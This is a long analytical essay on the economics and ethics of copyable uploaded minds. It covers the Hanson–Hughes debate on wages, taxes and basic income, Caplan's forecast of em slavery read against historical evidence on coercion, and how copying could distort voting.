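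Wealth would be less equal than wages. *Future Wealth Inequity*, another of Hanson's blog posts, compares human fortunes with the sizes of firms and cities. For each tenfold increase in wealth, the number of people who own more than that amount falls about 25-fold. The number of firms or cities above a given size falls only tenfold for each tenfold increase in size, so very large ones are more common. Hanson attributes the difference to the fact that people die at similar ages, tend to spend more as they get richer, and leave their money to heirs who may waste it. An upload who could pay for her hardware might live indefinitely and reinvest for as long as she liked, as a firm can. When Hanson wrote, the richest person had about 75 billion dollars, or 0.04 per cent of the world's wealth. If fortunes followed the pattern of firms, the richest person would have about 4 per cent, or 7.5 trillion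 dollars. The calculation rests on an analogy between uploads and firms, but it explains how a society with nearly equal wages could have far richer owners than ours.

### What Hughes objected to

In *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". In his summary, a huge population of uploads worked for the price of electricity and disk space, while a few very successful uploads ruled over them. Hanson replied that he had written nothing about a ruling elite. His essay discussed inequality among humans, some of whom would fail to insure themselves, and inequality in how many copies each upload would have. It did not predict whether ownership among uploads would be concentrated or widespread. He also said that he had been forecasting, not recommending, and that economists usually start with a simple case with little regulation, then compare it with regulated versions,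 counting the costs of monitoring and evasion.

Hughes didn't accept that leaving out politics was neutral. Hanson had written that politicians should tax uploads "if forced to act by their constituents". To Hughes this sounded like a grudging concession to unrest, and he thought an equal society needed such taxes from the start. He also doubted that investments would reassure people. He owned mutual funds and expected them to gain from a boom, but he still felt that unaccountable elites, content to see inequality grow, were deciding his future. He thought most people would try to ban uploading if it offered them this future.

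Hanson's complaint about the summary is fair, since his 1994 essay has no ruling class and he does propose a tax in it. But Hughes identified a weakness in the essay's main claim. Hanson showed that copying could make almost everyone better off if people held the right assets or received the right transfers. He said little about who would ensure that they did, and he admitted that political systems often fail to find deals that benefit everyone.

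Hanson and Hughes were closer on the economics than the tone of their emails suggests. Hanson said that cheap uploads would leave most humans without paid work under almost any policy, and that only a limit on the number of uploads could keep their wages far above the cost of making a copy. Hughes agreed that strong labour laws would reduce the number of uploads, and he saw this as a reason to have them. He compared them to laws that made parents send children to school instead of to work, which reduced the financial reward for having children.

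### Who counts as poor

Hanson repeatedly asked Hughes whom he would take from and give to. Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you", whether the people were humans or uploads and however many copies they had. Hanson objected that "poor" could have at least five meanings in his scenario, and that who counted as poor depended on which one was used.

In a hypothetical case, Ana is a biological human who gets 6,000 dollars a year from shares and needs 5,000 to live. Bea is an upload with a clan of a million copies. Each copy earns 750 dollars a year and costs 500 to run.

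| Measure | Ana | Bea's clan | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 6,000 dollars | 750 dollars | Ana |
| Income of the whole clan | 6,000 dollars | 750 million dollars | The clan |
| Income divided by the cost of staying alive | 1.2 | 1.5 | The clan |
| Income per head, counting copies that nobody has made | 6,000 dollars | Nothing for each missing copy | Ana |

The number of copies also affects what a transfer can do. A one-dollar tax on each of Bea's copies would raise a million dollars, enough to give 1,000 humans like Ana 1,000 dollars each. To raise every copy's income by one dollar, a government would have to take the entire incomes of 167 humans like Ana.

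The last row of the table includes minds that don't exist. If a tax took more than 250 dollars from each copy, they could no longer cover their running costs and the clan would shrink. Hanson considered the copies prevented by such a policy the poorest people of all, because they would have nothing. His fifth meaning concerns ability, since a few humans would have rare talents that could still earn good wages. It is unclear whether such a person is rich if she owns nothing and prefers not to work.

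Hanson leaned towards counting minds that might exist, and towards treating copies as separate people because copies would soon diverge. He gave some weight to humans' higher living costs, but much less if those humans could upload but refused. He would consider earning ability only for the income it produced. He added that nobody should feel very confident about such judgements.

Hughes denied that merely possible people have rights. He said Hanson's view seemed to lead to the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and happier one. Hanson replied that he had never found this conclusion repugnant. Hughes didn't know whether the law should treat a clan of copies as one very rich person or as a huge number of poor ones, and he saw the same difficulty with voting. He partly agreed with Hanson about humans who refuse to upload,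 because he also thought that people who turn down a cure for a disability weaken their claim to special help. But he warned that describing everyone who stays biological as undeserving would be a political disaster for anyone who wanted uploads and biological humans to live together.

If governments kept basing redistribution on individual incomes, money would flow from humans to uploads. *Em Redistribution* points out that most poor uploads would be copies of a few exceptionally successful people, while less successful humans might each pay for a few copies and give them generous incomes. A tax on high individual incomes would therefore take from the descendants of unsuccessful humans and give to the descendants of successful ones.

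### Taxing copies

Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, with the revenue going to those who would otherwise lose. He expected total wealth to grow more slowly under the tax than with untaxed copying, but faster than without uploads. In a footnote, he conceded that the policy would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately.

Copies could hardly pay the tax if their wages only just covered their running cost. If a copy cost 500 dollars a year to run and a government taxed it 100 dollars a year, clans would make fewer copies until the yearly wage rose to 600 dollars. Employers and their customers would then bear the cost of the tax, and a human in the same trade could also charge 600 dollars. A higher tax would protect human wages better but leave fewer copies to tax. The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate, thought a tax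 on rapid copying might make the poorest uploads poorer but could favour clans that invested heavily in a few successors.

How well a tax reduces inequality in the long run would depend on whether it falls on software or hardware. Growiec and colleagues surveyed policies for reducing inequality among humans after AI has automated most work. Their survey doesn't cover uploads, but its distinction between AI software and the hardware that runs it also applies to copied minds. Software can spread to all the available hardware almost at once, so in their model its share of income falls towards zero, and nearly all the rest goes to the owners of scarce hardware. A tax on the use of AI software, such as a charge for each unit of text that a model processes, could reduce inequality at first but would later raise almost nothing relative to the size of the economy. A tax on computers and robots would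 stay effective. By the same reasoning, a yearly charge on each running copy should stay effective longer than a fee for copying the file, because every running copy occupies hardware.

Owners can move hardware abroad more easily than workers can move, and without international cooperation owners would look for tax havens. Land and electricity are easier to tax, because land can't move and governments can measure electricity with existing meters. But natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today, according to an estimate by Trammell and Patel that the survey cites. Taxes on consumption discourage investment less than taxes on capital. They would be awkward in an upload society, however, because a tax office would have to decide whether an upload's electricity was her own consumption or her employer's business input. They also fail if machines use much of the economy's output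 for purposes other than human consumption.

Governments may not want to tax the rich much. *Em Redistribution* reports that big increases in top income tax rates over the past two centuries have mostly followed wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served. The top American rate, for example, rose from 15 to 67 per cent in 1917. Apart from the effect of such wars, these increases did not correlate with democracy, national wealth or the ruling party's ideology. Hanson calls this weak evidence that redistribution among uploads would depend on how often they fought large, expensive wars.

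### Basic income

Hughes favoured a basic income guarantee, meaning a regular payment to everyone regardless of work. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have found improvements in well-being and income security, with only limited effects on how much people work, but no country has adopted a permanent scheme. An equal payment leaves the gaps between people's incomes unchanged, so its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. When capital earns all the income, and the government taxes it and pays the revenue equally to everyone, their model reduces to:

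variance of incomes = (1 − tax rate)² × variance of capital incomes before tax

Suppose one person gets 9,000 dollars a year from capital and another gets 1,000. A 50 per cent tax raises 5,000 dollars, and each person receives half of it. They end up with 7,000 and 3,000 dollars, so the gap between them halves and the variance falls to a quarter of what it was.

The payment also has to grow with the economy. In Hanson's growth model, an economy with machine workers doubles every 18 months. If average human income grew as fast as the economy, a fixed payment that began at 20 per cent of that average would fall to 0.02 per cent after 15 years. Growiec and colleagues recommend tying the payment to capital income, but they expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

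Copying creates a problem that the survey had no reason to consider. If every upload receives the 5,000 dollars a year that a human needs, and a copy costs 500 dollars a year to run, then an upload who makes 1,000 copies of herself collects 5 million dollars a year for them and spends 500,000 on hardware. Any payment above the running cost would give uploads a reason to keep making copies until the money ran out, and any payment below it would starve humans who had no other income. One payment per clan would prevent this, but each member of Bea's clan would get half a cent. Excluding uploads would keep the scheme affordable for humans, but it would shut out the people who are poorest per head.

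A government could also save money by asking humans to upload, since the 5,000 dollars that supports one human for a year would support ten uploads. *Em Redistribution* suggests that aid might encourage or even require recipients to upload. An offer of uploading would not help someone who thinks it is a form of death.

### Owning shares before wages fall

In 1994 Hanson left preparation to individuals, advising them to hold varied assets. He has also proposed a kind of insurance in which a bank would split a share in a large investment fund into two claims. One would become a full share if most jobs disappeared, for instance if the proportion of people in the labour force fell from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years. The other would become a full share if they didn't. The bank takes no risk because exactly one claim pays out. If a full share costs 100 dollars and the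 job-loss claim costs 10, a worker can insure herself for a tenth of what the share costs.

People with no money can't buy even cheap insurance, and Hanson expected that some people who could prepare would not, and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake. Hughes asked whether Hanson meant to give mutual fund shares to everyone in rich and poor countries, and said he would welcome that.

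Economists now call a handout of capital to everyone universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues rate it and a basic income funded by capital taxes as the policies most likely to reduce inequality lastingly. Ownership today is very uneven. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything), American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public stocks above 0.9. One proposal would have large firms transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal shares to everyone. Contributions could be based on domestic sales, so that firms couldn't avoid paying by moving abroad.

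Fully equal ownership and a 100 per cent tax on capital income would each give everyone the same income. But under the tax, a few people would still own the machines and could evade it or press for lower payments. Equal ownership therefore does more to address Hughes's worry about unaccountable elites. It works only if people can't buy or sell shares, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again. That restriction conflicts with Hanson's advice to diversify through trade, and it would stop a poor human from selling her shares to pay for a scan.

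Redistribution is harder if digital minds own property. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which autonomous AI systems respect human property but also accumulate their own capital. If theirs grows faster, the human share of all capital shrinks towards zero. Inequality among humans might fall at the same time, so a government that tracked only that measure could report success while humans as a group became marginal. Reason magazine's account of *The Age of Em* describes a similar course, in which humans at first do well from their investments but uploads then outcompete them.

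### Limits on copying

Hughes was willing to limit the number of uploads directly. He argued that the right to reproduce has to be balanced against other rights, and that longer lives will raise the same issue for humans. He also suggested work rules, such as a 50-hour week and requiring uploads to spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on themselves. If employers had to pay for that time, each hour of work would cost them 43 per cent more. Hanson thought the main drawback of strict limits was that they would prevent a vast number of worthwhile lives, though he didn't consider this decisive.

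Limiting the production of computers and robots could also raise money. Under a plan by Larsen and colleagues, which Growiec and colleagues discuss, countries would cap this production, confine AI-run industry to special zones, and auction tradable permits to companies. Citizens would receive the proceeds as a dividend. This would affect incomes in the same way as a tax on hardware combined with a basic income, but it would be harder to evade because companies would have to buy a permit before building anything.

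Hanson illustrated the problem of enforcement with an upload called John Smith, who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Hardware for one upload costs 1 dollar a year, but regulation has raised the legal wage to 100 dollars. Hiring legally would cost John a million dollars a year, while running 10,000 secret copies of himself would cost 10,000 dollars plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies wouldn't report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or reliably estimate how many workers each product requires. Hughes agreed with Hanson that only global governance could stop such businesses from moving to a "free wage zone" abroad.

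But Hughes argued that evasion was no reason to give up. He broke the speed limit every day on his way to work and had received two tickets in ten years, because catching every driver would take far too many police. Trackers in cars could make enforcement cheap, and voters could then decide whether they wanted the limit enforced, raised or abolished. He expected technology to make inspecting computers cheaper too, and left it to public debate whether the loss of privacy was worth it. He also acknowledged that democracies have spent huge sums on security unwisely and damaged liberty in the process.

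Hanson guessed, without a model or data, that regulation could raise upload wages to at most about ten times their unregulated level, because the reward for cheating grows with the gap between the two. If that is roughly right, how much a limit would help human workers depends on the price of hardware. With a running cost of 500 dollars, a tenfold increase would bring the wage to 5,000 dollars, which is what a human in the invented example needs. Hanson assumed much cheaper hardware and an unregulated wage of 1 dollar a year, so even the strictest workable limit would raise the wage to only 10 dollars a year.

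## Whether digital workers would be owned

Hanson and Hughes assumed in their argument about wages and taxes that uploads would mostly be free, but Bryan Caplan expects "a large majority" of them to be slaves with "little human personality". He raised the possibility in June 2016 while criticising *The Age of Em*, and laid out his reasoning in five steps after Hanson complained that he hadn't explained himself.

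### Caplan's five steps

1. Most people would not see uploads as human, and neither would the law. Caplan thinks empathy evolved to help humans cooperate with each other, so people feel a little of it for large mammals but not much.
2. When uploading begins, humans decide whose brains to copy and what situation each copy wakes up in. If neither conscience nor law stops them, they will follow their own interests, and slavery is one of their options.
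3. The only selfish reason not to treat a worker as a slave is ignorance of how much she can do.
4. Copying removes that ignorance. An owner makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives and records what they achieve. He then threatens every later copy with terrible pain if it does less.
5. Human control lasts. Kind treatment costs more as the number of uploads grows, and owners who breed minds for docility, as farmers breed animals, have little reason to fear an organised revolt.

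Caplan had explained the third step on Econlib, in the June exchange. An owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90 per cent of his workforce. Slave owners couldn't set quotas well because they knew too little about each slave's ability, so they often mixed threats with rewards such as cash. Owners of uploads would know much more about their workers' abilities, because most uploads would descend from a few exceptional people.

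An owner may learn less from testing copies than Caplan expects. The few dozen copies come from one mind, so each can guess how the others will behave. If they all hold back by the same amount, comparing them won't reveal it, though fear might stop them from holding back. Peter McCluskey commented on Caplan's post that owners would have excellent information only if tasks changed little over long stretches of subjective time. For example, a copy's speed at drafting standard contracts is a poor guide to how well she should handle a new kind of dispute.

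Caplan considers his scenario a great outcome. He doesn't believe uploads would be conscious, so he thinks they would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder" while humans became rich and safe. The forecast doesn't require this belief, because a threat works on any mind that acts as if it fears pain, and a faithful copy of a person would. But the first step does depend on how many other people share the belief. One reader, Jan Mikkelsen, replied that if torture can make uploads work, it is reasonable to think of them as conscious. Another, Mark Bahner, expected people to see uploads as human and demand rights for them, such as a minimum wage, so he concluded that firms would build machines without emotions instead of copying brains.

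### Hanson's four packages

In *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats slavery as a bundle of property rights to control a person's pain, actions and income. Someone is a slave if another person owns all three rights. The owner may profit by handing some control back, and Hanson describes four ways of dividing it.

| Package | Actions | Income | Pain | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
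| Full control | The owner dictates them | The owner takes it | The owner often threatens and inflicts it | Rowing galleys, mining silver, picking cotton |
| Mixed control | The worker decides many details | The worker keeps what is left over, or gains status | The owner rarely uses it | Domestic slaves and slaves in complex jobs |
| Debt | The worker mostly chooses her job and home | The worker owes fixed payments, a share of her income, or both | The creditor can use it only in rare situations | Some slaves in southern American cities |
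| Ransom | The worker and her associates buy control back | They often owe the price to a new lender | The former owner gives up the right to inflict it | Slaves who buy their freedom |

In Hanson's 1994 essay, a contract lawyer's copy is in debt because she has to repay a loan for her hardware. Free people also give an employer some control over them when they take a job, and the main difference is how easily they can leave. An upload can leave only if she has other hardware to run on. If her employer owned all the suitable machines, she could be legally free but close to a slave in practice.

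Complex work favours the looser packages because the worker knows more about it than the owner does. The owner depends on her attention, judgement and creativity, and an angry worker has many ways to do damage. Letting her make decisions and keep part of her earnings may make the owner more money than inflicting pain would. Hanson expects full control to be efficient for some jobs in a large upload economy. For typical jobs, he thinks debt would work about as well as ownership, without harming motivation as slavery does.

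Hanson also argues that the way uploads would begin makes slavery less likely. The first ones would be well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, scanned in a world that forbids slavery. War produced most slaves in the past, and he expects war to remain rare. Poor people have sometimes sold themselves into slavery to avoid starving, but a poor upload could instead run more slowly, which would cost less. He grants that uploads would be easier to monitor and keep from escaping than human slaves were, and that attitudes to slavery could change.

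Caplan and Hanson disagree most directly about whether fear makes skilled workers productive. In the Econlib exchange, Hanson said that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work, and that the best comparison for uploads is the few hundred most productive people alive today. Caplan answered that the research Hanson relied on concerns workers who are free to quit. He gave the example of Stalin's top nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked "in the shadow of death" and soon built a bomb. He added that Soviet and Nazi camp labourers produced little because the camps existed to crush enemies. The nuclear programme shows that frightened people can do brilliant work, but not whether they would have done better or worse without the threat.

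Hanson called his historical survey a quick review, and some of it was wrong. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economist Bradley Hansen corrected Hanson's statement that slaves made up about 10 per cent of the population of the American South. The share was at least 25 per cent in Tennessee and 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hanson also wrote that white men fathered only 1 to 2 per cent of slave babies. Bradley Hansen replied that nobody knows the true figure, and that as many as 10 per cent of former slaves told African-American interviewers their father was white. He found it odd that Hanson classed indentured servitude, in which people contracted to work for a limited time, as a kind of slavery. Hanson suggested that poor credit markets might explain why owners didn't turn slaves into debtors, but historians have found well-developed credit markets that helped people buy slaves.

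Two of these corrections weaken Hanson's case against Caplan. Hanson used the small share of slaves in past societies as evidence that slavery wouldn't become the norm, but slaves were a majority in at least one American state. He also listed better credit markets among the forces that discourage slavery, but credit helped slavery spread in the South.

### When labour is scarce

Owning a worker is profitable only if the worker produces more than they cost to keep and control. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery* (1970) that this depends on how scarce labour is. He started from Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The Moscow government needed a large army and paid its servicemen with land. But land was plentiful and peasants were few, so landowners competing for workers had to pay them nearly everything the land produced. An estate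 could support its owner only after the government stopped peasants from leaving.

Domar condensed this into a rule. A farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. He also worked out when an owner would gain by replacing slaves with free workers:

free worker's output − slave's output > free worker's wage − slave's upkeep

An employer would prefer a free worker to an owned one only if her extra output more than covered her extra pay. In the earlier invented example, a digital mind costs 500 dollars a year to run. While trained copies are scarce, a free one might earn 5,000 dollars, so she would have to produce over 4,500 dollars a year more than an owned one. Once copying has pushed the free wage down to 510 dollars, just over 10 dollars of extra output would be enough.

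Slavery becomes less attractive as workers multiply. Domar wrote that when population growth drives wages down to subsistence, a free man costs little more than a slave and is probably less trouble, so owning people "becomes pointless". Land becomes the valuable thing to own. In an upload economy, the scarce property would be land, energy and hardware. A reader of Overcoming Bias applied the argument to uploads that earn 0.1 per cent more than their running cost. If watching an enslaved upload also costs 0.1 per cent of its running cost, the owner makes no profit.

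This is the best economic reason to doubt Caplan's forecast, but it applies least to the first years of uploading, when skilled copies would be few and their wages high. Their owners would gain most from slavery while governments were writing the first laws about uploads, and those laws might outlast the shortage. Domar noted that landowners imposed serfdom in Ukraine in the 18th century, after free land had run out, because labour was still productive enough to be worth controlling. Ownership would also stay valuable in any trade that only one clan had mastered, since its members could earn far more than they cost.

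England after the Black Death is a large exception to Domar's history. The plague made labour very scarce after 1348, but serfdom did not return. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little value there and guessed that landowners were divided, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract other landowners' peasants. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, Michael Postan, and later Douglass North and Robert Thomas, argued that scarcity had the opposite effect, weakening serfdom because empty farms gave peasants somewhere to go. Scarcity may therefore make owners want slaves and also help slaves leave. For an upload, the equivalent of an empty farm would be hardware whose owner was willing to run her and not send her back.

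Even where free digital workers cost almost no more than slaves, owners would prefer slaves if coercion got more work from the same hardware. Whether coercion could do that depends on the kind of work.

### Effort and care

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea distinguished effort-intensive work, such as digging, from care-intensive work, such as pruning vines. One job is more effort-intensive than another if it takes more extra care to make up for a given loss of effort. Pain can increase effort because fear and anger arouse the body. Strong arousal helps with physical work but not with mental work, so an owner who needs care does better to offer ordinary rewards.

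Mines show the pattern within a single workplace. At Potosí, a silver mine in colonial Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men at the seam were all free. Crops also differ in how much a careless or vengeful worker could ruin. Fenoaltea estimated that an American plantation had about 200 dollars' worth of vulnerable buildings, animals and equipment per slave, a quarter of the price of an average slave. In a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements alone were worth about as much as the slaves who worked them.

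Slave owners also changed their methods to suit the job. Econlib's encyclopedia entry on slavery reports that nearly three quarters of American slaves worked on plantations, where punishment was usually the cheaper way to motivate them. In towns, owners often let skilled carpenters and masons choose their own employers in return for a fixed sum or a share of their pay, and some of these slaves lived apart from their owners. *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* (Temin 2001) argues that Roman owners of that period freed slaves often enough to give them a reason to cooperate. These cases support Hanson's claim that complex work loosens control, but they also show that slavery can last a long time under looser control.

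Most work that uploads would do requires a lot of care. A copy whose hardware costs 1,000 dollars might maintain software that handles a bank's payments, and could cause losses far greater than she is worth by making a mistake that looks innocent. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that slaves working in gangs on American plantations did in about 35 minutes what a free farmer did in an hour, but digital minds have no muscles for an overseer to drive in this way. An owner of uploads could get more work per day without threats by paying for faster hardware, though he might still gain by denying copies rest and leisure.

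Full control over digital workers would suit routine work whose results are easy to check, such as sorting records. Ordinary software can already do many of these jobs without a mind that could suffer. Hanson lists automation among the forces that reduce slavery, and automation would probably first replace workers in the jobs where slavery works best.

### Selecting docile minds

Hanson found no direct data on whether slave owners valued docility. On Overcoming Bias he reported that American buyers paid more for craft skills and for a guarantee that a slave wouldn't fall ill or run away. According to the encyclopedia entry at Econlib, a blacksmith cost 55 per cent more than a prime field hand, while a disabled or unreliable slave sold for up to 65 per cent less. Hanson concluded that buyers cared little about docility, but those who paid extra for a slave who wouldn't run away were paying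 for something close to docility.

He also argued that docile people tend to be poor workers. Psychologists group docility with passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, but also with agreeableness and less openness to new experience. Neurotic people are less productive on average, and only the link with agreeableness suggests that docile people would do better work in most jobs.

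These averages matter to an employer who hires thousands of different people, but one who can copy workers needs only a single exception. If one lawyer in ten million is brilliant, calm and unusually obedient, her copies could fill the profession. Plantation owners couldn't copy their most obedient worker, so Caplan's point about selection is stronger than the history of slavery suggests. The copies could still have personalities, since a person can defer to her boss and have friends, opinions and a sense of humour. Someone who was obedient in a good career may also be less so after she wakes up as property. An owner who accepts only docile minds gives up abler candidates, whom a competitor could hire. The other way to get docile workers, training AI systems to want to serve, raises a separate moral problem.

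### Watching minds that run faster

McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that Caplan's threats work only if someone notices when a copy falls short. If an owner inspects the work once a day, a copy running at a thousand times human speed spends 1,000 subjective days, or 2.7 years, between inspections. If the owner takes an hour to read the copy's report, the copy does another six weeks of work in that time. If the owner takes a two-week holiday, the copy is alone for 38 subjective years. McCluskey compared such gaps to the longest sea voyages of past centuries, a setting in which slavery did not work well.

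Managers might run even faster. A manager running at a million times human speed would experience 2,700 years between daily inspections. McCluskey expected a company under close human control to be too rigid to compete with one whose managers could use their own judgement. He also asked what would stop uploads from founding their own companies and growing rich before humans could react.

An owner could pause each copy until a human had checked its work, but this would waste most of the copy's speed. A copy running at a thousand times human speed finishes a subjective week in ten minutes. If it then waits an hour for approval, it works only a seventh of the time.

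Digital overseers could keep up with digital workers. If overseers cost as much as workers and each watched ten of them, supervision would add 50 dollars a year to the cost of each worker. In the example where a free copy costs 10 dollars more than an owned one, this would exceed the savings from ownership, and the owner would lose money on every slave. Someone would also have to watch the overseers. McCluskey expected upload managers to sympathise with upload workers for the same reasons that human managers sympathise with human workers.

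Cheap software might do some of the supervision, since an owner can record everything a digital mind sends or receives. It could catch an escape attempt more reliably than it could recognise a lawyer who was arguing badly on purpose. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested a crueller way to save money, in which an owner would raise one upload in an extremely harsh environment, copy her, and only pretend that the punishments would continue. The owner would pay to teach fear only once, and the copies would need no overseer as long as they believed the threat. If Fenoaltea is right, though, the fearful copies would be worse at careful work.

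### Profit for owners and loss in total

American slavery was very profitable for slaveholders. For decades many historians believed otherwise, partly because Ulrich Phillips, a racist historian who defended slavery, had cited rising slave prices to argue that it was becoming a burden on planters. Sutch (2018) recounts in *The Economics of African American Slavery* how Alfred Conrad and John Meyer tested this claim in a 1957 conference paper, published the next year. They treated a slave as an investment. For men, they estimated the value of the cotton a field hand would produce over his life and subtracted the costs of food, clothing, supervision and land. For women, they added the value of the children, whom the owner could sell or put to work.

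On typical land, owning enslaved men returned 4.5 to 6.5 per cent a year, rising to over 10 per cent on the best Mississippi soil. Owning enslaved women returned 7 to 8 per cent. Other investments returned about 6 to 8 per cent or less. Later researchers checked the data and mostly confirmed the result. Sutch's best guess for the return across the South is 6 to 8 per cent.

A normal return on owning slaves is weak evidence about whether slavery will last, because if slaves had earned less for their owners, buyers would have paid less for them until the return was normal again. The price of digital workers would adjust differently because they can be copied. A planter who wanted another worker had to buy a slave or wait for a child to grow up. The owner of a digital worker could copy its file for little more than the price of hardware, so competition would push the price of an ordinary copy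 close to that cost.

Slavery can be profitable and still lower total welfare, because owners ignore costs that fall on the enslaved. Hornbeck and Logan (2023), in *One Giant Leap*, estimated that emancipation was worth a 35 per cent increase in American aggregate productivity. By this they meant the value of everything the economy produced minus all the costs of producing it, including costs to enslaved people that nobody paid for. Their formula is:

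total gain = number of people freed × (yearly cost to each enslaved person − yearly cost to the enslaver)

The enslaver's cost was about 60 dollars a year, half for the enslaved person's food and other consumption and half for the capital tied up in owning her. The cost to the enslaved person is much harder to measure. Hornbeck and Logan's 2025 revision gives three estimates, replacing the single figure of 35 per cent with a range of 4 to 35 per cent. The middle percentage in this table is calculated from the revision's other numbers.

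| What counts as the cost to an enslaved person | Dollars a year | Gain as a share of 1860 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that might persuade a free person to do gang labour | 100 | 4 per cent |
| The same, plus pay for the hours outside work | 180 | 12 per cent |
| The value people place on their lives | 420 | 35 per cent |

The largest estimate comes from research on how much extra pay people want for dangerous jobs. Someone who would accept a 1 per cent higher yearly risk of death for an extra one and a half years' pay values her life at about 150 times her annual income. For a free farm worker earning 40 dollars a year, that is 6,000 dollars, or 420 dollars a year at 7 per cent interest. Hornbeck and Logan assume only that people would often risk death for freedom, not that slaves would rather have died. The lowest estimate avoids the comparison with death by counting only the harder work,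 and it still shows a gain.

None of this gain came from extra cotton. Farm output in the slave states fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880. Hornbeck and Logan report that the economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch attributed the fall to freed people working less, not to destruction in the Civil War. Output had been high because owners could force enslaved people to do work that harmed them more than its product was worth.

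If uploads feel nothing, as Caplan believes, the only costs of owning one are hardware and electricity, and the owner pays for both. If they can suffer, the owner's profits are the same but don't reflect that suffering. Competition wouldn't correct this, because an enslaved upload can't refuse work even when its suffering outweighs the value of what it produces.

Owners can also shift the burden of enforcement onto other people. According to the Econlib entry, most able-bodied white men in the South had to serve on slave patrols, pay a fine or hire a substitute, even if they owned no slaves. Federal law required free states to return people who escaped. Public enforcement like this weakens the argument that the cost of supervision would cancel out the small profit from owning an upload. If public inspectors searched for runaway copies at taxpayers' expense, slavery could stay profitable even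 if wages were close to the cost of running an upload.

The same entry describes how southern states blocked what Hanson calls ransom, in which slaves buy their own freedom. Owners could often profit from ransoming skilled slaves, who might earn more in a free job. But a large, prosperous community of free Black people would have made it easier for others to escape or resist, and by the Civil War seven states had banned owners from freeing slaves without the legislature's approval. Owners of uploads would have a similar reason to oppose ransom, because freed copies could offer hardware to those still in bondage.

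### Copies made in secret

Slavery could also survive in a society that bans it and has little economic use for it. Someone might steal a saved mind, or secretly keep a copy after a legal job ended. Slavers in the past had to capture and transport each victim, but a thief could copy one stolen digital mind to supply any number of workers. Hanson concedes on Overcoming Bias that where the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive upload could fill "a whole slave sector". Where the law banned it, people could still make such copies in secret.

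A thief avoids the cost of training and doesn't need the original's consent, but must still pay for hardware and power. Where free copies earn 510 dollars a year and cost 500, a stolen one brings in only 10 dollars before the cost of concealment. Theft pays much better where something keeps wages high, so a limit on copying that protected human wages would also make stolen minds more valuable. If the state charged 4,500 dollars a year for a permit to run a copy, for example, each hidden copy would save its owner that much.

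Hanson's imaginary businessman John Smith relied on secret copies of himself who wouldn't report him. But a stolen copy would have good reason to call for help, so her captor would have to cut her off from the network or inspect everything she sent. She then couldn't do most management or negotiation work, but he could still make her do isolated tasks whose results he could test, such as finding weaknesses in software.

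Some captors might want a copy for extortion or torture rather than labour. A copy remembers her original's passwords and private life, so a criminal could force secrets out of her or demand money from the original to stop hurting her. In a comment on Caplan's post, Jan Mikkelsen imagined a religious group that obtains a copy of someone it considers a sinner and runs it in endless torment. Low wages and the need for careful work would not protect a copy from such a group, because it isn't trying to make a profit. Police who freed one victim would still not know how many other copies existed.

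## Legal rights and votes for minds that can be copied

A society that banned the ownership of digital minds would still have to decide which other rights to give them, such as holding property, receiving public support, copying themselves and voting. Voting is especially difficult. Democracies give every adult citizen one vote, which works partly because nobody can produce adults quickly. A human child takes about two decades to reach voting age and may disagree with her parents by then, but a copy of an adult digital mind could be ready to vote the day it was made, with all of the original's opinions.

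### How copying could decide an election

Suppose a country has 100 million human voters, who split 60 to 40 over a new tax. The minority has 40 million votes and needs more than 60 million. If some of its members upload themselves and make just over 20 million copies, who can all vote, the minority wins. It pays nothing for this if the copies earn enough to cover their running costs.

Votes would be cheap even if the copies couldn't find work. At the 500 dollars a year per copy from earlier examples, 20 million copies would cost 10 billion dollars a year, or 250 dollars for each human in the minority. If the law required only that a voter be running on election day, a party could rent hardware for that day for about 27 million dollars. Closer elections would take fewer copies to overturn, just over 2 million if the result were 51 to 49.

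The majority could copy its own members in reply. The side with more hardware or better credit would then win elections, even though each mind still had one vote. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) warns that a single firm could create huge numbers of digital persons with a right to vote, which would concentrate power in the firm.

Copied uploads might not vote as the party that paid for them expects. For example, if the original lives on rental income and her copy lives on wages, the copy may soon favor taxing landlords. AI systems with designed preferences would vote more reliably. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such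 minds.

### Rules for sharing votes

The simplest change is to give each copy clan one vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest in the 2020 draft of *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone who duplicates herself might have to share her voting power with the duplicates. The minority in the example would then still have 40 million votes after making copies, so it would have no electoral reason to make them.

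Giving each clan one vote becomes harder to defend as clans grow. If 1,000 of the 100 million humans had 10 billion copies between them, the copies would be 99 per cent of the population and share 0.001 per cent of the votes. Each copy would have about a ten-millionth of a vote, even if she had spent decades apart from the rest of her clan and agreed with them about nothing. A clan could also gain votes by disguising its members, altering each copy's memories and temperament until she had some claim to be a new person and the founder of a new clan. The question of what counts as a new clan arises immediately with AI systems, because a developer can train many different systems from one base model.

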